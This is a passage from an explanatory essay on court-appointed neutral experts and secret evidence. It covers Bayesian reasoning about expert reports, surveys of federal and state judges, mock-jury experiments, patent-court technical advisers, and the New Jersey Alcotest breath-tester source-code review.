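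A neutral can help even before examining anything, because disclosing a secret to someone bound to keep it harms the owner much less. An owner who still refuses has a weaker excuse, and the court can more reasonably hold the refusal against them. The argument fails if the owner has good reason to fear that the secret will leak, either from the neutral or through cross-examination.

### A worked example

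Suppose a court initially believes there is a 30% chance that a secret device is defective. An honest neutral expert, who is right 90% of the time whether a device is defective or sound, examines it and reports that it is sound.

This report can come about in two ways. The device may be defective and the neutral missed it, which has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Or the device is sound and the neutral got it right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a defect after the report is

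0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63) ≈ 4.5%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the neutral merely repeats the owner's claim that the device is sound. A defective device then gets a report of "sound" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and a sound one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The chance of a defect becomes

(0.3 × 0.28) / (0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.92) = 0.084 / 0.728 ≈ 11.5%.

The same report of "sound" now leaves a risk of a defect two and a half times as high. Even this neutral is far more useful than the owner's own expert, who would say "sound" regardless and so leaves the chance of a defect at 30%. A report of "defective" from either neutral would raise that chance to about 79%, because someone who only repeats the owner's claim never says "defective".

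If the court independently chooses a second neutral with the same 20% risk, and the second also reports "sound", each probability of that report enters twice:

(0.3 × 0.28²) / (0.3 × 0.28² + 0.7 × 0.92²) ≈ 3.8%.

So two neutrals who may not be independent of the owner are slightly better than one who is certainly honest, as long as whatever might compromise one does not also compromise the other. If the 20% risk is instead of a rigged demonstration that would fool both, the second report of "sound" barely helps.

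| Chance of a defect after the reports | Neutrals certainly honest | Separate 20% risks | One shared 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral reports "sound" | 4.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Two neutrals report "sound" | 0.5% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| One reports "sound", the other "defective" | 30% | 54% | 30% |

Honest neutrals can also make the same mistakes, for example if they use the same testing tool, and then the real figure is higher than the 0.5% in the table. A second neutral also adds a fee and one more person who knows the secret.

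### What the models leave out

The example assumes that the court knows the neutral is right 90% of the time and can do the arithmetic. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) suggests one way to get such a figure: experts could report how they did on test cases with known answers. That is practical for fingerprints, but there may be no comparable cases for testing the neutral on a one-off secret program. Lay people may also miss the limits of an expert's competence. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a lay judge who must tell a real expert from a quack by using elementary facts to rule out impossible claims, but a judge knows few such facts about code that nobody outside the company has seen.

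Most of these models also leave out repeat business. Botelho, for instance, assumes that the court and the parties meet only once, so nobody has a reputation to protect. But even a neutral with no existing conflict of interest may want more appointments from judges or consulting work from the industry. A reputation for accuracy could keep the neutral honest if mistakes came to light, but mistakes about secret evidence often won't, while the evidence's owner will notice an unfavorable report.

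The most serious omission for secret evidence is probably the owner's control over what the neutral can see. A chapter on drug companies and regulators in Herlem's *Three Stories on Influence* (2017), written with Otto Swank, comes closest to covering it. In the model, a company knows how well its drug works and how bad the side effects are. It cannot forge evidence, but it can show the regulator the benefits and hide the side effects. If the benefits look large enough, the regulator may approve the drug even though it knows the company has held something back. Herlem's real example is rofecoxib, a Merck painkiller that American regulators approved in 1999. Merck withheld information about its risks and withdrew it in 2004, after doctors had prescribed it to around 80 million people.

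In Herlem's model, the regulator can prevent this by refusing approval unless the company provides evidence on every uncertain aspect of the drug. A court could likewise refuse to credit a finding of "sound" unless the neutral, not the owner, chose which files to read and which tests to run. But to choose the files, the neutral has to know which ones exist, and often only the owner can provide that information.

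## Surveys of judges and counts of appointments

American judges have appointed very few neutral experts, although economic models usually assume that a court can have one whenever it would help. The fullest account of the reasons is still Cecil and Willging's study, which began when a member of the Federal Judicial Center's board asked why judges made so little use of Rule 706.

### How often judges appointed experts

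In January 1988 the Center wrote to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 (20%) had ever appointed an expert under the rule. Those 86 had made about 225 appointments in total, but 45 had made just one, and four had made ten or more. Cecil and Willging then interviewed 68 of the 86 by telephone.

The survey's number was much larger than published opinions would have suggested. A computer search at the time found only 47 reported cases in which a judge had appointed an expert or discussed doing so at length.

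Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought a court-appointed expert would be helpful in at least some kinds of cases, and they most often suggested patent cases. But patent cases made up only 96 of the 9,263 civil cases that ended during or after a trial in the year to June 1990.

The judge first suggested the appointment in 54 of 61 cases, and a party did in the other seven. In 52 of 68 cases, neither side formally opposed the appointment. That figure overstates the parties' willingness because it leaves out cases in which a judge dropped the idea after a party objected.

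The rule also had some effect when judges did not appoint an expert. Among judges who had appointed an expert once, about a third said they had also used the threat of an appointment to encourage a settlement. One judge who had never made an appointment found that after he raised the subject, lawyers either settled or toned down their own expert's position. The drafters of Rule 706 had hoped for this effect, but the evidence for it is the judges' own impressions.

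### Why judges held back

Cecil and Willging asked 81 federal judges, including 18 who had never appointed an expert, why appointments were so rare. Jurs (2012), in *Questions from the Bench and Independent Experts*, asked state trial judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota a similar question, and 118 of 209 replied. The federal judges answered in their own words, while the state judges chose reasons from a list, which probably explains some of the higher figures in the second column.

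| Reason for few appointments | Federal judges (81) | State judges (118) |
|---|---|---|
| Few cases need one | 50 | 69 |
| Respect for the adversarial system, or concern about interfering with it | 39 | 91 |
| Hard to find a suitable neutral | 14 | Not on the list |
| Paying the expert | 14 | Not on the list, but 17 wrote it in |
| Judge sees the need too late | 13 | Not on the list |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 | 37 |
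| Party experts make one unnecessary | Not counted separately | 62 |

Finding a neutral expert was easier than some judges feared, and only six of the 66 who described how they chose one had trouble. Forty-one of the 66 chose without suggestions from the parties, and 29 of those relied on personal or professional contacts. A few judges appointed friends or former law clerks, and one asked his wife, who worked in the relevant field, for names. Cecil and Willging found no sign that relying on contacts had done harm, but they worried that the parties might see such an expert as biased.

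Payment was awkward because the judge had to make the parties pay for testimony that might cause one of them to lose. Some parties refused, and the judge had to hold a hearing or order them to pay. If one party was too poor to pay its share, most judges were unwilling to charge the whole fee to the other and decided the case on the evidence they had. Only six of the appointments described in the interviews were in cases with a poor party, although such a party is the least able to hire its own expert.

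Judges often saw the need too late. In 21 of 52 cases they appointed the expert just before or during the trial, and only one of those trials had a jury. A judge sitting alone can pause the trial for several weeks while an expert studies the evidence, but keeping a jury waiting is much harder. A dispute over secret evidence may give the judge more warning, since arguments about access usually begin when the parties exchange documents before trial.

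### How much influence the experts had

Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the court had resolved the disputed issue in line with the expert's advice or testimony. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said it had. Two said it had not, and both had sat without a jury and decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical question. Another two said the expert had explained the evidence without giving advice, and three had combined the expert's information with other sources.

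A neutral might be much less decisive in an ordinary case, because these judges had appointed experts when the other evidence was missing or deadlocked. Of the 45 who had made a single appointment, 27 described cases in which both sides had experts, who often disagreed completely, and 13 described cases in which at least one side had none. In either situation, almost any credible new testimony could settle the matter.

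Agreement with the expert is also an imprecise measure of influence. Twenty-one of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. Seven of their cases had settled after the expert reported, so in those cases the judge was comparing the report with what the parties had negotiated. The judges' answers also cannot establish that the expert was right.

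The parties did not test the experts very hard. They took formal depositions in only about one case in four. Most of the experts who testified faced cross-examination, but no judge recalled one being flustered by it. The right to question a court's expert is the main safeguard in Rule 706, but it seems to have offered less protection in practice than the rule suggests.

Juries heard the court's expert in a dozen of the cases, and in nine of them the judge thought the expert's testimony had dominated. In one case, many workers claimed damages over their working conditions, and a court-appointed physician examined them all. The juries followed the physician's finding on every worker, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. That is fairly strong evidence of influence, because juries that simply sympathized with one side would not have followed findings that favored the other.

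The best-known figures come from Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio who routinely appointed medical experts in asbestos cases when the parties' doctors contradicted each other. At trial Rubin asked the expert only how they had prepared, whether they had an opinion about asbestos-related disease in the plaintiff, and what that opinion was. The lawyers could then cross-examine the expert. Rubin later reported that in 13 of 16 cases, juries had agreed with the court's expert about whether the plaintiff had the disease.

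If the juries had been tossing coins, they would have agreed with the expert that often only about 1% of the time. But frequent agreement can also occur without influence. If the expert and the jury each independently found no disease in 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or in about 13 of 16 cases. In the four verdicts Rubin had earlier described to Cecil and Willging, both the expert and the jury found no disease every time. The 13 cases are therefore consistent with a strong influence on jurors but do not prove it, and jurors in mock trials have not shown the same deference.

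### Secret and restricted evidence in the interviews

In one of the cases, the court's expert had to examine a product's secret ingredients. The judge and the parties arranged for the defendant's agent to tell the expert the ingredients and discuss nothing else. This addressed the main danger of a private meeting, that the owner of a secret will use the meeting to argue the case.

The arrangement only works if the owner's list is complete. An expert who doubts the list can analyze the product to see whether it matches. An expert who receives source code can check it by building the program and comparing the result with the version customers use. Both checks require the court to give the expert more than the owner chooses to hand over.

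A judge in another case did order that kind of access. The dispute was over a plan to build a school for children with multiple disabilities on a site that might lie on an earthquake fault. The parties' experts disagreed bitterly, and the defendants had denied access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove their case, but he thought this unfair when the defendants had kept them from the evidence. After the trial he reopened the case, appointed an expert, and ordered the tests the expert recommended. The tests ruled out the danger, which the evidence available to the plaintiffs could not have done, and the judge refused to stop the construction.

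A third judge had to decide whether some business documents were privileged, meaning that their owner could lawfully withhold them. The judge and a court-appointed expert went through the documents together, and the expert explained the business purpose and significance of each. The parties had chosen the expert and helped write the instructions, so the side that could not see the documents had some say in who reviewed them.

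Most of the fifteen engineers in the study were there to explain technology to the judge, and six of the fifteen knew about computer hardware or software development. One judge admitted to being "in almost total ignorance" of software before getting help. Another told the expert to explain the terms and how the systems worked, but not to decide the case. A third ordered the expert to answer the central question of whether a device infringed a patent. The difference between these instructions matters a great deal when the underlying evidence is secret, because a party that hasn't seen its opponent's design can contest a general explanation of the technology, but can hardly contest the expert's conclusion about the design itself.

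### Later counts

Jurs found that 22% of the state judges had appointed an expert at least once, almost the same share as among federal judges in 1988. The similarity may be misleading, because several of the state judges described appointing people to evaluate child custody, which has little to do with technical evidence. Jurs also summarizes a 1998 survey by Carol Krafka and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, in which 74% of federal judges said they would not appoint a Rule 706 expert, and a 1999 survey by Shirley Dobbin and colleagues, in which 57% of state judges said the same. Both surveys covered how judges manage expert evidence, not whether they had ever appointed an expert, so their results do not show a trend.

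Court records give a better idea of how rare the appointments are. Willging, Hooper and colleagues (2000), in *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity*, searched the dockets of 445,729 federal cases closed in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, then studied a random sample of the matches. Judges or parties formally considered a special master or a court-appointed expert in about 2.7 cases per 1,000, and judges made an appointment in about 60% of those. They appointed Rule 706 experts far less often, in less than one case in 10,000, which would be fewer than 45 cases over the two years.

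Most of the appointments that Willging and colleagues studied depended on the parties' consent, or at least on their not objecting. Judges were significantly more likely to drop a proposed appointment when it was opposed. The study also found less influence on case outcomes than Cecil and Willging had. Fewer than one in five of the masters' actions appeared to determine the result of the case, and about as many appointments had no apparent influence on it. This is to be expected, because the sample included many masters who managed the exchange of evidence or supervised a settlement.

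Technical masters could still take over much of the judge's thinking. One told the interviewers that the judge had asked for tutoring, but said "I was still doing all of the substantive work". Masters typically charged about $200 an hour. In the twelve appointments with a known total, the median bill was about $63,000, and a quarter of the bills were $315,000 or more.

### Patent courts and the Waco advisers

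Judges in patent cases have had a particular reason to seek help since 1996, when the Supreme Court's *Markman* decision made the judge, not the jury, responsible for interpreting a patent's claims. The claims are the sentences that define what the inventor owns. *Taming Patent* (Wiley, 2003) cites one appeals judge's disputed estimate that the Federal Circuit reversed 37.3% of trial judges' claim interpretations. Wiley, a law professor and California judge, urged federal judges to consider all three kinds of neutral.

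Even so, neutrals remained unusual in patent cases. Kesan and Ball (2009), in *A Study of the Role and Impact of Special Masters*, examined the 5,550 patent cases that closed in 2005 and 2006. The docket sheets mentioned a special master in 116 of these cases and recorded work by one in 85, or about 1.5% of the total. Nearly all the masters were lawyers, but of the 37 whose undergraduate subject could be identified, 34 had studied a technical one. These masters were therefore better prepared than most lawyers to read technical evidence.

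Special masters left a thin record of their work. Rule 53 requires an appointing order to state what record the master must keep, but only 15 of the 56 orders that Kesan and Ball could obtain did so. Only 38 set rules for private communication.

Technical advisers are harder to count because they do not have to file a report. K&L Gates lists examples of appointments in patent disputes in five states, with relatively many in the Eastern District of Texas, but does not provide a full count.

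The most intensive known use of advisers was in Waco, in the Western District of Texas. Curriden's *Patent Lawyers* (2022) reported that plaintiffs filed 2,622 patent suits there after Judge Alan Albright took the bench in September 2018, and that the court received about a quarter of the country's new patent cases in the first half of 2022. Winston & Strawn's *Judge Albright Modifies His OGP Order Governing Procedures* reported that Albright added technical advisers to his standard procedures for patent cases. In a suit against the retailer Lowe's, the court's *Order Appointing Technical Advisor* named Joshua Yi to advise on the preliminary and final interpretations of the patent claims.

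Yi had been Albright's law clerk and managed all his patent cases for 16 months. According to the biography in RPX's *Joshua Yi*, he worked on about 100 claim interpretation hearings in total as clerk and adviser. Patent Progress (2021), a blog critical of the court, reported that one of the Waco advisers had earned more than $700,000 in the first half of 2021.

This is far more frequent than the "hen's-teeth rare" appointments that the First Circuit envisioned in 1988. Regular work gives an adviser experience, and an adviser who depends on the judge for future appointments has less reason to please either party. But the parties may find it hard to complain. Some lawyers told Willging and colleagues that they would be reluctant to object when a judge proposed a former law clerk as special master.

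The Waco appointments are also limited evidence about secrets, because a patent is public and both sides can read the claims that the adviser interprets for the judge. Secret code usually matters later, when the court compares those claims with the accused product. In Kesan and Ball's cases, 40% of the masters with recorded work helped with claim interpretation, while only 8% to 12% worked on infringement or validity. Another 32% worked on the exchange of evidence, including privilege disputes, which is closer to the problem of access.

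The Waco docket later shrank. Helmers and Love found that patent filings in the district fell significantly after the court began assigning the cases to judges at random. The decline presumably reduced the number of advisers too. No one appears to have published a count of the Waco appointments or compared the accuracy of the judge's rulings with and without an adviser.

No recent national figure appears to exist for any of the three kinds of neutral either. The best estimate of how often federal judges appoint a Rule 706 expert still comes from cases that closed in 1997 and 1998, before most disputes over secret software reached the courts. The newest study on the Federal Judicial Center's page about court-appointed experts dates from 2001 and describes two panels in the silicone breast implant litigation. The latest national count of patent masters covers cases that closed in 2006, and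 technical advisers seem never to have been counted nationally.

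## Experiments on how jurors treat a court's expert

A judge who sees a jury follow the court's expert cannot know whether the jury would have followed the same person as a party's witness. Researchers can test this by staging a trial for mock jurors (people who play the part of a jury), changing who chose the expert, and keeping the rest of the trial the same. In the best-known experiment, the expert had no more influence when chosen by the court than when chosen by a party. In others, independent experts changed verdicts considerably, and in one of these some jurors stopped considering other important evidence.

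### Whether the court's choice adds weight

In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) had 686 registered voters watch one of nine versions of a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Only the 540 jurors deliberated; the other 146 people were alternates. One version had no expert. The other eight varied whether the expert was partisan or court-appointed, whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced, and whether it concerned rape trauma syndrome (a set of symptoms that some victims develop) or a polygraph test.

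Jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than a partisan one. They also did not consider the trial less fair or the judge less competent when the court supplied the expert. This offers some reassurance to judges who hesitate to interfere with the adversarial system.

The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. If the versions had equal numbers of viewers, about 300 people saw each kind of expert. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect a difference in yes-or-no verdicts only if it is about 11 percentage points or more. The actual minimum was probably higher, because jurors who deliberate together influence one another, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

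Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, used a civil case about a car accident injury. Each side called its own medical expert, and in some versions a court-appointed expert also testified and agreed with one of them. The plaintiff was always an individual, but the defendant was sometimes a corporation. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favored a corporate defendant.

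That looks like much stronger influence than Brekke and colleagues found, but Cooper and Hall added a third expert, whereas Brekke and colleagues changed an expert's status. When a third doctor agrees with one side, the other is outnumbered two to one, no matter who appointed that doctor. *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence* (Grenier, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) points out that mock jurors who heard no court's expert generally sided with the plaintiff too, so agreement with an expert who favored the plaintiff is weak evidence of influence. Jurors also sided with the expert who favored an individual defendant, which is stronger evidence.

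The corporate exception fits other research. In *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, MacCoun presented people on jury duty with cases that differed only in whether the defendant was a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. In one of the two experiments, jurors were more likely to hold the corporation liable and awarded more against it. The exception could matter a great deal for secret technical evidence because a company usually owns the code or formula. A neutral who inspects a company's code and finds nothing wrong may have trouble convincing a jury.

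### Experts whom jurors had a reason to trust

In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested a different way of making an expert neutral. A party asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary chooses and pays an expert who reviews the case without knowing which side asked. A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. In some versions one of the experts was blinded in this way, and in the control version neither was.

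The researchers had written negligent care into the case, but only 46% of the control jurors found negligence. A blinded expert doubled the odds of that verdict when supporting the plaintiff and halved them when supporting the defendant, which would move the 46% to about 63% or 30%. Damages rose or fell by more than $100,000.

Blinding may have worked better than court appointment because it gives jurors a concrete reason to trust an expert: someone who doesn't know who is paying cannot shade an opinion to please them. The jurors also saw a blinded expert and an ordinary one in the same trial, which made the contrast easy to notice. A later chapter, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, found that deliberating civil juries also considered blinded experts more credible, but that in a criminal case blinding helped the defense and not the prosecution.

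Jurors have good grounds for suspecting hired experts. Robertson and Yokum cite a comparison of chest X-ray readings in asbestos cases, in which the plaintiffs' radiologists found abnormalities 95.9% of the time and a panel commissioned by defense lawyers found them 4.5% of the time. In an experiment described in a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, people with training in clinical psychology assessed whether a bank robbery defendant was responsible for his actions. Those hired by the prosecution found him more responsible than those hired by the defense, even when the opposing experts had to write a joint report. The court-appointed experts showed less bias, and their existing sympathies for either side did not affect their ratings.

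So a court's expert probably deserves more weight than a party's. But blinding would be hard to combine with secret evidence, because an expert who has to ask a company's engineers about its code will soon know whose code it is.

### When jurors stop looking at the evidence

Deliberating jurors in Brekke and colleagues' experiment were less affected by whether testimony was one-sided or balanced when it came from the court's expert than when it came from a partisan expert. Grenier and colleagues add that jurors also remembered the partisan testimony slightly better. Perhaps people listen more critically to a witness they expect to be biased.

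Grenier and colleagues tested the same worry with 346 people recruited online. Each read about an audit firm that had missed a fraud in which a mining company overstated the amount of gravel in its large outdoor piles. In half the versions, the auditors had used a specialist to help measure the piles, as auditing standards recommend, but the company had bribed the specialist. In the other half, the auditors had not used one. Some readers also learned that a panel of independent auditors had studied the firm's working papers, interviewed staff at both companies, and reached a conclusion about negligence.

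| Share of mock jurors who found negligence | Auditors used no specialist | Auditors used a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 69% | 26% |
| Panel found negligence | 66% | 64% |
| Panel found no negligence | 38% | 10% |

Using a specialist reduced the odds of a negligence verdict by a factor of six when there was no panel and by a factor of five when a panel had cleared the auditors. It made little difference when a panel had found negligence.

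Ignoring the specialist can be reasonable, because the panel knew about the specialist too, and a juror who trusts the panel has no reason to count that fact again. But this would justify the same deference to a panel that cleared the auditors, and jurors did not defer to that panel as much. Grenier and colleagues think jurors want to blame auditors for an undetected fraud, so jurors accept a finding of negligence easily and examine the opposite finding more closely. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers originally expected jurors to ignore the facts whatever the panel concluded, and they acknowledge refining the prediction afterwards.

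The cases with a specialist also suggest how much a mistaken neutral could sway jurors. In an earlier experiment cited in the study, only 4 of 26 practicing auditors considered the firm negligent on those facts. A panel that found the firm negligent would have disagreed with most of the profession, but that finding raised the share of negligent verdicts from 26% to 64%.

The panel had more effect on jurors who rated it as more credible. But jurors gave those ratings after their verdicts, so some may have found the panel credible because they already agreed with it. The jurors read transcripts for about 25 minutes, did not deliberate, and learned the panel's conclusion only from the lawyer and party expert whose side it helped. A neutral expert who testifies in person might hold jurors' attention better.

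A Canadian experiment offers some evidence that points the other way. In *Comparing jury focus and comprehension of expert evidence between adversarial and court-appointed models*, Smith, Kannemeyer and colleagues (2020) showed students videos of scientific testimony in a criminal case. The students paid a lot of attention to the expert's personality and manner under both systems, but with a court-appointed expert they seemed to focus more on the science and understand it somewhat better. This is apparently the newest experiment to compare the two systems directly.

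In that study, the court's expert replaced the party experts, so the students may have understood the science better because they had no dispute to follow. Understanding testimony is also different from testing it, since a juror can follow a calm, uncontradicted explanation and be less likely to notice what it leaves out.

Difficult testimony makes jurors rely more on who is speaking. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, varied the complexity of scientific evidence and the strength of the expert's credentials in a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made the plaintiff ill. The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1995), which funded this line of research, reported in a press release that complex language made jurors more likely to judge testimony by the expert's credentials than by its validity. Jurors also disliked experts who charged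 high fees. A neutral expert who explains a complicated program in technical language may therefore persuade jurors by reputation alone, though a high fee may reduce that advantage.

### Making party experts more truthful instead

If the problem with party experts is that they mislead jurors, a court might penalize false statements or check what the experts say instead of appointing a neutral expert. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, compared such measures using 324 students and multiple-choice math problems. Unlike trials, these problems have a known right answer.

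Students had 60 seconds for each problem and won 50 cents for a correct answer or lost 50 cents for a wrong one. In most versions they first heard from two "experts", who were other students who had seen the answer. One expert earned money when the other students answered correctly, and the other earned money when they answered incorrectly. The students knew about these incentives but not which expert had which. In some versions the experts were fined for lying. In others the experimenter checked their statements and replaced any false ones, and in still others the two experts exchanged reasons before the students decided.

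In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) then separated the easy problems from the hard ones, which fewer than half the students could solve alone. The table shows estimated average earnings per problem. A few estimates exceed the 50-cent maximum because they come from a statistical model.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 cents | 2 cents |
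| Two opposed experts | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Opposed experts exchange reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| $15 fine for each lie | 53 cents | 40 cents |
| All statements checked | 45 cents | 38 cents |
| 50% chance of a check | 50 cents | −9 cents |

Two opposed experts did not help much on their own. The earlier article's abstract describes their effect more favorably, but its detailed results show an improvement mainly when both experts told the truth. In that case the students saw that the experts agreed and sensibly believed them.

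Letting the experts argue helped students with easy problems but made no difference on hard ones. The expert who gained from wrong answers lied every time, and on a hard problem most students could not tell which argument was wrong. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. A jury listening to two software engineers is in a similar position to these students.

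Fines and full checking helped with both kinds of problem, and even a $1 fine worked well. But the person doing the checking already knew the right answer, so full checking was equivalent to having a neutral expert who is never wrong. The results for partial checking were erratic. Students lost money on hard problems when there was a 50% chance of a check, but when a $1 fine for anyone caught lying was added, they earned 43 cents, more than with full checking alone. These differences are probably due as much to the small groups as to the rules.

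Both experts in these experiments also knew the truth, unlike an opponent who has never seen a company's code. A fine for lying would deter the company's expert only if someone else could discover the lie, and when the evidence is secret, that requires a neutral or another outsider with access to it.

### Why judges report more influence than experiments find

In the Federal Judicial Center's 1993 survey, judges nearly always reported outcomes consistent with their expert's advice, but most of those cases never reached a jury. Grenier and colleagues cite Van Dusen's 1962 count of malpractice cases in a Pennsylvania federal court, where juries agreed with the independent expert in only 12 of 19 cases. Real juries may therefore follow a court's expert less often than the survey suggests.

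Much of the remaining difference comes from what each method compares. The judges reported whether the outcome matched the expert's view, while Brekke and colleagues measured whether court appointment made an expert more persuasive. An expert can decide the case without that advantage. Suppose any credible expert triples the odds in favor of the side they support. If each side has one expert, the two cancel out, and a jury that began evenly divided remains so. A third expert, appointed by the court and with the same influence, then moves the odds to three to one, so the jury sides with that expert 75% of the time.

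Verdicts also exaggerate shifts in individual opinion. In the gravel case with a specialist, a panel's finding of negligence raised the share of individuals who found negligence from 26% to 64%. Among juries of twelve drawn at random from each group, about 2% would start with a majority for negligence without the panel's finding, and 77% with it. Deliberation might change some of those results, but a judge who saw only verdicts would get the impression that the panel dominates jurors.

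The choice of cases adds to this. The judges had mostly appointed experts when the other evidence was missing or deadlocked, whereas researchers usually write cases with a reasonable argument on each side and enough other evidence for jurors to form a view without the neutral expert.

Jurors may also give the court's expert no more weight on average than a party's expert, but pay less attention to the court expert's reasons. A judge would see that the jury accepted the expert's conclusion, but could not tell whether it would have accepted a badly reasoned one just as easily.

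### Evidence that the jurors cannot see

None of these experiments tested whether jurors respond differently to a neutral when they cannot see the evidence the neutral describes. Grenier and colleagues came closest, because their panel had read working papers and interviewed staff. But every juror who heard from a panel had the same limited view of that material, so the experiment cannot show whether jurors would have deferred less if they had seen more of it. The hard math problems are less similar, because although most students could not check the answer themselves, they had no neutral to listen to.

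In the missing experiment, jurors might defer more to a neutral when they have nothing else to rely on, or they might distrust conclusions that nobody shows them how to check. An official setting alone does not seem to persuade them. In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) ran many experiments, including national surveys, and found that describing political claims as testimony in court or Congress rarely had a significant effect on people's responses.

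A suitable trial might concern an injury that a motorized wheelchair's software may have caused. The manufacturer says that the software is sound, and an expert who has inspected it agrees. The researchers would vary three things:

- Who the expert works for: the court has appointed the expert in half the versions, and the manufacturer has hired the same actor in the other half.
- What everyone else can see: in half the versions the jurors see the important passages of code and the test results, and the injured person's expert can comment on them. In the other half only the inspecting expert has seen them.
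- How good the inspection was: the expert either chose which files to read and which tests to run, or mostly watched a demonstration by the manufacturer.

An experiment would need to vary how the expert inspected the code, not only whether the expert is right. If nobody else can see the code and the testimony is identical, jurors cannot tell a correct expert from a mistaken one. But they can hear how the expert inspected the code, and a careful juror should put less trust in an expert who relied on the manufacturer's demonstration. If jurors make that distinction when the code is visible but not when it is hidden, secrecy is making them defer to the expert's conclusion without asking how the expert reached it.

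Suppose the quality of the inspection changes verdicts by 25 percentage points when jurors can see the code and by 10 when they cannot. Detecting that 15-point difference reliably would take about 1,400 people if each decided alone, roughly twice as many as Brekke and colleagues recruited. Some should deliberate in groups, since Brekke and colleagues found the loss of attention among deliberating jurors, and that would require even more people. The researchers should also vary what the judge tells jurors about the reason for the secrecy, because some may assume that a company that keeps its code secret is concealing a problem.

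## Cases on secret forensic software in criminal trials

The jury experiments did not cover cases in which a company refuses to reveal how its program produced the evidence against a defendant, though real defendants already face this. In American criminal cases, the program often belongs to a company that is not a party to the case. The prosecution relies on the program's results, and the defendant asks to read the source code. Companies and prosecutors usually reply that outsiders can check the program without reading it, through black-box testing, in which someone gives the device samples with known values and sees whether its answers are right. New Jersey tried both black-box testing and a source code review on the same machine.

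### A breath tester with secret code

In New Jersey, a blood alcohol level of 0.08% is enough by itself to convict a driver of drunk driving. By 2008, police in 17 of the state's 21 counties measured it with the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics. Twenty drivers challenged the machine, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the dispute to a special master, the retired appeals judge Michael Patrick King (*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, 2008).

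Draeger was not a party and declined King's invitation to become one. King proposed a protective order, but the company refused to disclose the source code under any conditions. King concluded that he could treat this refusal as evidence against the machine, which is the kind of skepticism that Milgrom and Roberts's model supports. He then heard four months of testimony from eleven witnesses for the State and two for the defense. Without the code, he had to rely on black-box tests, in which the Alcotest measured vapor of known alcohol content. In February 2007 he found the Alcotest reliable, subject to some changes.

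Draeger then asked to join the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed. The court gave the defendants a chance to have the code examined because constitutional rights were at stake and Draeger was now a party. It did so even though it saw considerable merit in the argument that a machine's inner workings matter little if its results are consistently correct.

The New Jersey Supreme Court originally wanted one neutral reviewer. Its April 2007 order in *State v. Chun* told the defendants to propose an independent software firm and pay for the review. If Draeger objected and the two sides could not agree on a firm, King would choose. They did not agree, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to choose. Saks's expert dilemma had therefore arisen before the review began, since a judge who cannot evaluate code may not be able to evaluate code reviewers either.

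The court then let each side choose its own firm at its own expense. Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess* identifies them as Base One Technologies for the defense and SysTest Labs for Draeger. The court still called the firms independent, but they were party experts. Their reports reached different conclusions, and King held ten more days of hearings to resolve the differences.

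### What the code revealed

The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that turns alcohol into an electric current, so two breaths give four readings. If the readings are close enough to each other, the machine reports the lowest one and drops the third decimal place, so 0.079 becomes 0.07. If they are not, the test requires a third breath, which makes six readings.

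The Alcotest's programmer had reserved memory for only four of the six readings. This caused a buffer overflow, in which data that doesn't fit in the reserved space spills into neighboring memory. The overflow altered the second breath's fuel-cell reading. If the original reading was the lowest of the six, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

Suppose a driver gives these three breaths:

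| | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First breath | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Second breath | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third breath | 0.084 | 0.083 |

The second and third breaths agree, so the correct result is 0.079. The machine should report this as 0.07, which is below the limit. The faulty program skips to 0.081 and reports 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the error, and the company's programmer, Shaffer, explained it and admitted causing it. The printed report still showed all six readings correctly, so the correct result could be calculated afterwards with a formula Shaffer supplied. The formula first identifies which breaths agree and then takes the lowest reading among them. In the court's example, the first breath measures about 0.03 and the other two about 0.09. Only the last two agree, so the correct result is 0.08, even though the report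 shows lower readings from the first breath.

The court ordered the State to apply the formula to every report with three breaths and give the calculations to the trial courts. It also corrected the formula, because Shaffer had used a tolerance that the court rejected. The State had earlier doubled the permitted difference between breaths, so fewer drivers had to give a third. Without that change, perhaps 5% of drivers would have had to. The court acknowledged that the wider tolerance had hidden how much the error mattered.

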